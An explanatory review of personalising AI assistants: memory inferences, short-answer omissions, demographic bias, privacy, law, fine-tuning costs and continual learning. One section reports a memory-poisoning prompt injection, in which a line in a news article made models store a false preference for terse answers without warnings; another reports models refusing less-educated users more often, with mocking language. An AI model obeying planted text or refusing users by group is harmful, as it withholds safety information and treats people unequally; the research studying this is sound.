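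The facts a model stores about its user may also be guesses. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces how companies came to advertise memory as a way of being known by an assistant, and objects that a memory log holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". A test in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) supports this objection, though it covered only two users. GPT-5.5 started with three facts about a simulated user and had inferred an average of 125 attributes after eight conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred about 50. None of the models withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5, for example, kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for the first time.

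### What short answers leave out

The developer's preference for two-sentence answers can lead the model to leave out information she needs. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) wrote 100 everyday questions with the help of a language model. For each, the user needed to know two or three points to avoid harm or make an informed choice. In one, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator out of the rain. Without a stored preference, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite warned against running it in the garage because of carbon monoxide.

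Adding the note "Prefers short, simple answers" made every model leave out necessary points more often. The share of answers that missed at least one necessary point rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini, from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78% and 96% of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The note also made models more likely to choose for the user when the right answer depended on her priorities, such as when she was deciding between two kinds of life insurance. Gemini did this in 38% of such cases, compared with almost none without the note.

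Length explains most of the omissions. Answers written with a note about the user missed a necessary point 14 percentage points more often overall, but only 3 points more often than equally long answers written without one. Some short answers still included the main points, so Cahyono tested two ways to keep those points in. The first was an instruction never to omit decisive information and to mention when details were missing. In the second, the model listed the necessary points before it received the user's profile, then wrote a simple answer that had to include them. Cahyono tested both in a harder situation, where the notes described an anxious user who liked short answers and the user also asked the model to keep it simple.

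| Model | Answers missing a necessary point | With the instruction | With the list first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% | 10% |

The instruction mostly led models to state that they had left something out. Making the list first restored more of the content but required one extra call to the model. It is a practical way to separate what is true for everyone in the user's situation from how she likes to read it. Cahyono did not show that the omissions cause harm. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, its plans were about equally good in nearly all conditions, probably because it could fill the gaps from its own knowledge. A person who had never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning could not fill those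 gaps.

### Worse answers for some groups

Personal information can also make a model treat people unequally. An early study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), put a short biography before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered the questions on misconceptions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Nearly 44% of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language. The biographies were partly caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect, and all three models are long out of date.

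Later results are mixed. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model never refused requests for career advice from any of eight groups defined by age, gender or nationality, although the tone of the answers varied. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had two small open models write sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user stated that he was Black. When the request imitated African American or Singaporean English instead, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers contained more negative material. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect requests with a language model's help, so the requests may differ from how people actually write. The result still suggests that some refusals depend more on the mention of a group than on the content of the request.

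How a person writes may also affect the quality of the answers they receive. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that requests with better organisation and vocabulary received answers that were better in the same respects. For grammar and spelling, the association was negative.

Cahyono's results are the most relevant to current assistants because the personal details were in memory. Notes that described the user as anxious and "not good with numbers" made three of five models leave out necessary information 7 to 12 percentage points more often than irrelevant notes of similar length did, although the notes contained no request for shorter answers. Describing the user as a professional in the relevant field brought no improvement. Models also wrote such notes after a single remark in an unrelated conversation, so a user's remark about struggling with a parking form could affect what a model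 later tells her about her pension.

Providers can look for unequal treatment by changing one attribute in a profile and repeating the same questions. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* proposes a measure for suggestions that a model leaves out:

difference = E(group) − E(everyone else)

E is the share of people for whom a suggestion would have been useful but did not appear. If E is higher in the group than among other people, the model may be withholding the suggestion from the group, or the suggestion may just be useful to more people in it. The provider has to check for the second explanation before drawing a conclusion. The simplest precaution is to leave an attribute out of the context when the answer should not depend on it.

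### Private facts in the wrong setting

People share information with a particular setting in mind. The developer might tell her assistant about a hospital appointment so that it can plan her week, but she would not want it to mention the appointment in an email to her manager. HUSH-Bench, a 2026 test by Xu and colleagues, checks whether assistants bring up sensitive history uninvited. It compares their answers with those they give without memory and those they give when users explicitly invite them to use the history.

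That comparison suggests asking the user before using a sensitive fact. Frequent questions would be tiresome, so an assistant could ask only about subjects such as health, or when its answer will go to somebody else. Jain and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing users which notes influenced an answer and letting them adjust how much the assistant personalises. Keeping the notes on the user's phone or computer would reduce what a provider can lose in a breach. But if the model runs on the provider's servers, the device still has to send the relevant notes with each request, and they can still turn up in an answer where they don't belong.

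In a company, private information can also reach the wrong colleague. The program that indexes the company's documents can often read all of them, even when the person searching cannot. If the developer asks about her team's budget, the search might return a spreadsheet of salaries, and the model would summarise it like any other file. The application should check her current permissions during retrieval and remove forbidden documents before the model receives anything. Telling the model to keep salaries secret is a much weaker safeguard. Notes and summaries need the same restrictions as the documents they came from.

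Fine-tuning rules out such a check, because the weights do not store documents separately, each with its own list of permitted readers. A company should train a shared model only on material that all its users may read, or train separate adapters for groups with different access.

Trained weights can also reveal their training text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2 word for word, including names and telephone numbers. A private adapter may be at particular risk because it is trained several times on the same small amount of personal text. Anyone who obtains the adapter, or can send requests to a model that uses it, might recover parts of that text. The adapter therefore needs the same protection as the text itself.

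### Notes planted by outside text

An assistant that reads web pages, emails and documents may mistake something in them for a statement by its user. Cahyono asked models to summarise a news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants, then had them write notes about the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro recorded in every case that the user wanted very short answers without warnings, although she had never said so. Gemini's later answers to unrelated questions missed a necessary point in 93% of cases, compared with 21% when the article did not contain the line. For DeepSeek, the figures were 84% and 7%. After the article with the line, Gemini's full answer to the question about the generator was "Under an eave or awning."

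The line had nearly the same effect on these two models when it came from a forwarded email, a search result or a shared document. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved it. GPT-6 Luna sometimes saved a preference for brevity but never the part about warnings, and its later answers did not get worse. Models can therefore avoid storing the false preference. The danger also exists outside experiments. Cahyono cites a February 2026 Microsoft report on links that offered to summarise a page and carried instructions for the assistant's memory.

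Each model in the test wrote notes after every session, whereas commercial assistants save notes selectively and may filter them. Commercial assistants could also record the source of each note and store preferences only from the user's own messages. A label such as "from a web page, 3 December" would help the user notice a false note and would let the provider remove every note from a page that turned out to be malicious.

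### Deleting a note and deleting what a model has learned

A planted note does no further harm once the user has deleted every copy of it, because the model receives only the text that remains. Removing a fact from trained weights is much harder. In a simple form of training, each step changes the weights by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(dₜ, θₜ)

Here dₜ is the training example at step t, η is the learning rate, and ∇L(dₜ, θₜ) is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error on that example fastest. Each step depends on the current weights, θₜ, which all the earlier examples have influenced. If the developer's message was example 500, every later step would have been slightly different without it, so subtracting the change from step 500 would not produce the model that would have existed if she had never sent the message.

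The reliable way to remove an example's influence is to retrain from a point before the model used it. This is easy for a private adapter, because a provider that has kept the user's remaining history can delete the adapter and train a new one on that history within minutes. Retraining is expensive for a company's own model or for weights that many users share. LINEUP stores only eight private numbers for each user, but deleting them would not remove what its shared factors had learned from the people in the training data.

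Researchers are also developing machine unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a particular fact. These methods take much less computation than retraining, but it is difficult to prove that the fact is gone, because a model that doesn't produce it in one test may still do so when the question is worded differently.

### Legal duties

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats a profile of an identifiable person as personal data, including anything an assistant has inferred about them. A provider needs a legal basis for storing the profile, should collect no more data than the profile's purpose requires, and must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate. Information about health, religion or political opinions needs a further justification, such as explicit consent. Users can request a copy of their data, have mistakes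 corrected and, in many cases, require the provider to erase it. The provider normally has one month to respond. An employer that decides how an assistant uses its staff's data has these duties too.

California's Consumer Privacy Act, which applies mainly to larger businesses, also counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information. Residents can ask to see and correct this information. Their right to deletion covers what a business collected from them, so it may not cover everything an assistant inferred.

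The law is less settled for trained weights. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must consider how likely it is that someone could extract the data. California amended its law in 2024 to clarify that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. A provider would struggle to argue that an adapter trained on one person's messages and stored under her account is anonymous.

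## When one general model is better and when a customised one is

A private adapter costs money to train, store and test, and it brings legal duties, so it has to improve the answers enough to justify both. Whether it does depends on how much it can learn about the user from the available data and on how many requests share the cost. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of each.

### How much weight to give one person's data

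Suppose a provider wants to estimate how long the developer likes answers to be. Users in general prefer an average of 200 words, while the five answers she has rated highly average 120. Using 200 would ignore what she has shown. Using 120 would rely on five answers that may have been short only because the questions were easy. Statisticians recommend a compromise called partial pooling:

estimate = w · (her average) + (1 − w) · (everyone's average), where w = n / (n + k)

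Here n is the number of examples from her, and k is the noise variance (how much one person's examples scatter around that person's true average) divided by the variance between users (how much those true averages differ). If one person's examples typically scatter by 180 words and people's averages by 40, k is 180²/40², or about 20. Five examples then get a weight of 0.2, and the estimate is 184 words. Eighty examples with the same average get a weight of 0.8, which lowers the estimate to 136.

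The table gives the expected squared error when k is 20, scaled so that using everyone's average gives an error of 1. Using her own average gives an error of k/n, and using the mixture gives k/(n + k).

| Examples from the user | Everyone's average | Her own average | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

With five examples, relying on her data alone is four times worse than ignoring it. This may be why PerFit did so badly when it had only one article per journalist.

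The value of k depends on what the provider wants to know. When the developer says that her company uses Go, there is almost no noise, so k is close to zero and one message is enough. If people hardly differ on something, k is very large and even hundreds of examples should have little effect. This could explain why Eldagla and colleagues gained nothing from personal weights, even for people who had made more than 200 comparisons. It also fits the general pattern that assistants can use a stated fact after one conversation but have difficulty learning a person's taste from their choices.

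An organisation has many more examples, so its own data can get a weight close to 1. The organisation's average is also a better starting point for each employee than the world's average, because colleagues resemble one another more than strangers do. If the variance between colleagues is a quarter of the variance between people in general, k rises from 20 to 80, and the developer's 80 examples get a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8. Once a company has adapted a model to its own work, customising it further for each employee therefore adds less.

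LINEUP, which stores eight numbers per user, comes close to partial pooling. It starts from a guess based on other users and corrects it with the individual's examples. Sui and colleagues tested how much of the useful correction fits into eight dimensions per layer, which they chose using only other people's histories. For movie tags, these dimensions held 12.9% of the total correction needed for new requests, but 34.7% of the benefit that the user's own history could provide. For news categories, the figures were 17.0% and 29.4%. Other people's data therefore helps show where individual differences are worth learning.

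The comparison with language models is limited. Averaging works for answer length because 160 words is a sensible compromise between 120 and 200, but no such compromise exists between calling `chargeAgain` and calling a public library's function. The formula also treats all examples as equally informative, although 80 from the developer's old job may be less useful than five from her new one. A language model can infer much more from a single remark than averaging allows, because it learned during pre-training which traits tend to go together. Training can also damage unrelated abilities, which the formula doesn't account for.

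### When training pays for itself

Suppose the developer's company sends 20,000 tokens of rules and examples with every request. It could instead train a model on them and leave them out. Considering costs alone, training pays only after

N = F / (c − h)

requests. F is the cost of training for one generation of the base model, c is the context cost saved per request, and h is the extra cost per request of hosting the customised model.

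Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, because they can reuse the stored intermediate results. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists prices of $4 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for cached input. At the cached price, 20,000 tokens cost $0.004. If training costs $40,000 and hosting costs nothing extra, the company recovers its money only if it makes at least ten million requests before replacing the base model.

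Falling prices have pushed this point further away. Anthropic charged $1.50 per million cached tokens for Opus 4.1 in October 2025 and $0.50 for Opus 4.8 in mid-2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on a price-comparison site, lists $0.40 for OpenAI's newest large model. OpenAI charges $0.01 for its small model, GPT-6 Luna.

| Model | Cached price per million tokens | Cost of 20,000 tokens | Requests needed to recover $40,000 |
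|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $1.50 | $0.03 | 1.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.50 | $0.01 | 4 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.40 | $0.008 | 5 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | $0.004 | 10 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.01 | $0.0002 | 200 million |

If each of the company's 1,000 employees sends 20 messages a day on 230 days a year, they send 4.6 million requests a year. With Opus 5.5 as the alternative, recovering the training cost would take more than two years, before hosting costs. Renting a single GPU to host the model, at an assumed $3 an hour, costs about $26,000 a year, or $0.0057 per request. That is more than the $0.004 saved per request, so the training would never pay for itself through shorter context. Staff also add to F. According to Lorica, the core team behind the Thomson model had roughly 30 scientists and engineers.

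Agents can change the result because they may call the model dozens of times per message and send the same instructions each time. At 30 calls per message, the company would reach ten million in 17 working days. However, much of an agent's context is files and test results from the current task, which training cannot replace. A small customised model can also be cheaper to run than the general model it replaces, which makes h negative.

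The formula also leaves out the quality of the answers, which may matter more than the cost of context. Suppose the customised model saves a developer one minute in every hundredth request, and her time costs $60 an hour. That is worth $0.01 per request, two and a half times the saving on context, and lowers the break-even point from 10 million requests to 2.9 million. A company should therefore find out whether training improves the model's answers before calculating how many tokens it would save.

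For one person, the main obstacle to using a private adapter is hosting. If the developer had 20,000 tokens of personal context, sending them with her 4,600 requests a year would cost $18 if they were always cached, or $368 if the cache always expired between messages. Training a small adapter for a few minutes costs less than a dollar in GPU time, but running it on a GPU of her own would cost $26,000 a year. A private adapter makes financial sense only if many users share the base model it runs on.

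### The case for one general model

A general model can improve in many fields at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 49.1% on a difficult coding test, compared with 32.4% for its predecessor. Scores also rose from 17.9% to 41.3% on a set of freelance projects, from 44.8% to 73.4% on reading charts, and from 27.6% to 64.9% in simulated robotics. A company that had customised an older model for one of these fields could have lost its lead over general models with this one release.

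A developer may have trained a general model for each field in which it improves, so gains in many fields do not prove that skills transfer between them. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. A general model may therefore be partly a collection of specialised skills that the provider has paid for. Customers benefit either way, but they should not expect equally fast progress on skills that no provider trains for, such as writing C3 AI's private programming language.

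Another advantage of a general model is that its context can be changed immediately. If the developer's company changes its refund rule, someone can edit one line and the next request will use the new rule, whereas a model trained on the old rule may keep applying it. But the new line has to reach the model and stand out from the rest of the context. Opus 5.5 did much better when given only the relevant snippet of a conversation than when given the full history, so a company that keeps adding rules to its context may lose some of this advantage.

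New general models also overtake old customised ones. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 performs as well as Fable 5.1 on most work, and it costs 40% as much per token. A company that had trained a cheap substitute for Fable 5.1 could now use Opus 5.5 instead.

A company can repeat its custom training on each new base model, as C3 AI and Thomson Reuters do, and this may get cheaper. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes PorTAL, a method that learns an adaptation once and moves it between base models, refitting only a thin layer for each new one. The moved adapters kept about 98% of the improvement from a newly trained LoRA adapter, though only on models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights.

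### The case for a customised model

Even when a codebase is too large to fit in a prompt, training a model on it may be unnecessary, because search can usually find the relevant part. At Tencent, fine-tuning added little once the models could retrieve similar code. Training helps more when the model lacks a skill and not just a fact, as with C3 AI's private language.

Training can also teach a model practices that nobody has written down. An experienced reviewer may reject a change because it "doesn't look like our code" without being able to state a rule. A model trained on thousands of accepted changes can still learn the pattern, as Giagnorio and colleagues' models learned to call `readProperty`. But a few well-chosen examples in the context might teach the same pattern.

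Speed is a stronger argument for customising. Customers can pay for faster general models. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 5.5, for example, is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the normal price. But a 2.5-fold speedup would only cut the two minutes that C3 AI's general agents needed to 48 seconds, which is still far slower than Narwhal and far too slow for code completion.

Companies may also want more control over the model they depend on, and The Data Exchange names greater control as a reason businesses may turn to open-weight models. Providers can withdraw a service, as OpenAI's decision to end self-serve fine-tuning shows, and they can set conditions on the use of general models. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. It also sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, although organisations can apply for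 adjusted safeguards. For a time, customers could not use Fable 5 at all. These are reasons for a hospital software company or a security firm to run a model itself, but not necessarily to customise it, because an unmodified open-weight model on the company's own servers gives the same control.

### Learning on the job

Some people in the field think that assistants will not be able to do whole jobs until their weights change as they work, which they call continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel, writing for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), said he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models to help produce the show. He concluded that large companies have been slow to use such models because it is hard to get humanlike work out of them, not because managers resist change. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed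 that continual learning was a major gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues by analogy that notes are not enough. A student who has never played the saxophone tries it once and writes notes for the next beginner, who reads them, tries it once and adds more. However many students do this, no set of notes will let a beginner play well at the first attempt. The learning has to accumulate in a brain, and Patel expects the same of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

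The opposing view is that longer contexts and better notes will be enough. A base model is not much like a beginner, at least in programming, because it has learned from far more code than any person has read. Notes about a payments library may therefore be all it needs to use the library well. If so, the developer's assistant only needs to be told about `chargeAgain`, and lower prices for cached text make it practical to include that note every time.

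The evidence supports this view for facts but doesn't settle it for skills. General models with tools managed most of C3 AI's tasks, but a trained model did better. Written instructions did little to help the coding agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested. Notes also leave out details, such as an assistant's correction of a user's mistake. Better notes would fix that, but some kinds of skill can't be written down.

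Investors are funding attempts to change models' weights. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) compares current models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on tattoos and photographs. Aubakirova and Bornstein write for the venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial interest in new AI companies. *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, 2026) reports on one such company. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* promises customers specialised AI systems that keep learning from real work and remain the customer's property. *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (Hornstein) describes First Person Labs, a startup that aims to go beyond the notes that ChatGPT and Claude Code keep about individuals.

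The two approaches can work together. Jessy Lin, a founder of the startup Engram, wants models to store new knowledge deep in their weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, she says she expects this to work alongside the tools that now manage context.

Continual learning that updates a model's weights would probably suit large organisations better than individuals. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 has to generate more than 2,400 texts at a time to use its GPUs efficiently. The number is high because each token needs only a small part of the model's weights, while a varied batch makes the GPU read most of them. If continual learning changed all the weights, one person's version would run with a batch of one, which Patel thinks could be more than 100 times less efficient.

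Even the developer's company would be too small. If 1,000 people each request 20 replies in an eight-hour day and each reply takes 30 seconds, the model writes about 21 replies at a time. If each message required 30 calls, it would write about 600 at a time. Adapters avoid most of this problem because users share the base model, so the calculation matters only if adapters turn out to be too limited for learning on the job.

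Weights that learn would also make it harder to switch providers. Patel notes that he can now start a program with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. If one of them had spent months learning about his work, switching would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new one. He expects providers to offer discounts to companies that let models learn from their work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those that refuse. Safety testing would also have to change, because tests before release are a poor guide to a model that changes every day, and one customer might plant harmful behaviour in weights that others use. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead.

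### Turning documents into weights

Ordinary fine-tuning is too slow for a model that has to learn something new each day. In 2026, several research groups tested hypernetworks that generate an adapter from a document in one step. They resemble P2P, which generates an adapter from a user's profile, but they are meant to store the document's content.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, started from a technique called context distillation. One copy of a model reads a document c and a question x. Another copy reads only the question, and training changes its weights until its answers y match those of the first:

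minimise KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + Δ) )

Context distillation learns a new change in the weights, Δ, for every document, which can take minutes. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained a hypernetwork on many documents to produce a suitable Δ for a new one immediately. The hypernetwork takes as input the vectors that the frozen model computes in each layer when it processes the document, and turns them into a LoRA adapter.

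The test used a small model with about 2 billion weights and questions that require combining facts from long documents. A score of 1 means the model did as well as when it had the document in its context.

| Method | Relative score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.857 | 0.2 seconds |
| Distillation with 25 generated questions | 0.745 | 465 seconds |
| Distillation with the test question itself | 0.901 | 40 seconds |

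The last method is an ideal case, because a real system would not know the question in advance. Doc-to-LoRA also saves memory. In a separate test on a 128,000-token text, the ordinary model needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer, while the model with the adapter needed less than 50 megabytes. Once the hypernetwork exists, the cost of adding a document in the break-even formula falls to almost nothing.

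The saving comes with less accurate answers, which may be acceptable for background knowledge but not for a rule about the payments database. Charakorn and colleagues also suggest that the hypernetwork may have learned to treat every later question as being about the document. If so, an adapter made from someone's personal history could bring up that history where it doesn't belong, as some memory systems do with notes.

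*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the frozen model's own weights as part of the hypernetwork, and *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the weights for all layers together. Devine and colleagues used a much larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion weights. They gave it unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens in the form of adapters and measured how often it predicted the next token correctly, given the correct preceding text. Accuracy was 84.9% with an adapter and 63.4% without. The adapter removed about 59% of the errors, but the model still got roughly one token in seven wrong, so it had not stored the document word for word.

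Devine and colleagues expect that most users will also keep the document in the context to get more accurate answers. They cite a 2026 method, LatentSkill, in which adapters made from instruction files worked better than putting the files in the context. But if the document stays in the context, the adapter doesn't make the context any shorter, so it is only worth using if it improves the answers. Devine and colleagues' hypernetwork is practical for companies that change models often, because no more than about 10% of it is specific to one base model and moving it to another takes relatively few resources.

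Adapting a model to all of a company's documents is harder than adapting it to one. Doc-to-LoRA makes a rank-8 adapter for about every 8,000 tokens and joins the adapters together. For a codebase of 50 million tokens, the combined rank would be about 50,000, while a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns cannot have a rank above 4,096. The adapter would be many times larger than the matrix it changes. *Latent Merger* (2026) points out that choosing a single document's adapter for each question doesn't solve this, because a question may involve several documents. It proposes a small network that merges the hypernetwork's internal summaries of several documents before producing one adapter of limited size. A company would still need a good search to choose which documents to merge.

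*vSFT* (2026) applies the same idea to learning on the job. A supervisor tells an agent in words what it did wrong, and a hypernetwork turns the comment into a change in the agent's weights. The developer could write "use `chargeAgain` for declined cards", and the agent would make its next attempt with slightly different weights. People can store and edit the text, and generate the adapter only when they need it. If the rule changed, the developer could correct the sentence and produce a new adapter, which avoids much of the difficulty of removing a fact from trained weights.

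### Sending requests to different models

A company can use different models for different work. Thomson handles only a small share of the work in CoCounsel, and Lorica reports that Cursor offers its own Composer model alongside those of other companies. C3 AI uses Narwhal for documentation and customer support as well as code. A specialised model can be worthwhile if it takes over one large or unusual part of the work. Only the requests it receives count towards breaking even, so a model that needs ten million requests and gets a tenth of the traffic breaks even once the company has sent a hundred million.

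Something also has to decide where each request goes. A program that does this is called a router, and its mistakes can cancel the benefit. Suppose the specialised model scores g points higher than the general one in its own field and l points lower elsewhere. If a share s of requests belongs to that field and the router chooses correctly with probability r, the average gain is

s · r · g − (1 − s) · (1 − r) · l

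Suppose a tenth of a company's requests are about its own code, where the specialised model is 20 points better than the general one, but it is 10 points worse on everything else. Compared with always using the general model, a router that picks the right model 95% of the time improves the average score by 1.45 points. One that is right 80% of the time lowers it by 0.2 points, because it sends so many ordinary requests to the specialised model. Choosing the model by task is safer, because the system doesn't have to guess what the user wants. A contract-review button or a code-completion feature, for example, can always use the specialised model.

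Another arrangement is to try the cheaper model first and pass the request to the more expensive one if the answer fails a check. If the specialised model costs $0.002 per request, the general one costs $0.02, and 30% of requests need both, the average cost is $0.008. This works well for code that has tests but badly for the developer's emails, because no program can reliably tell whether an email sounds like her.
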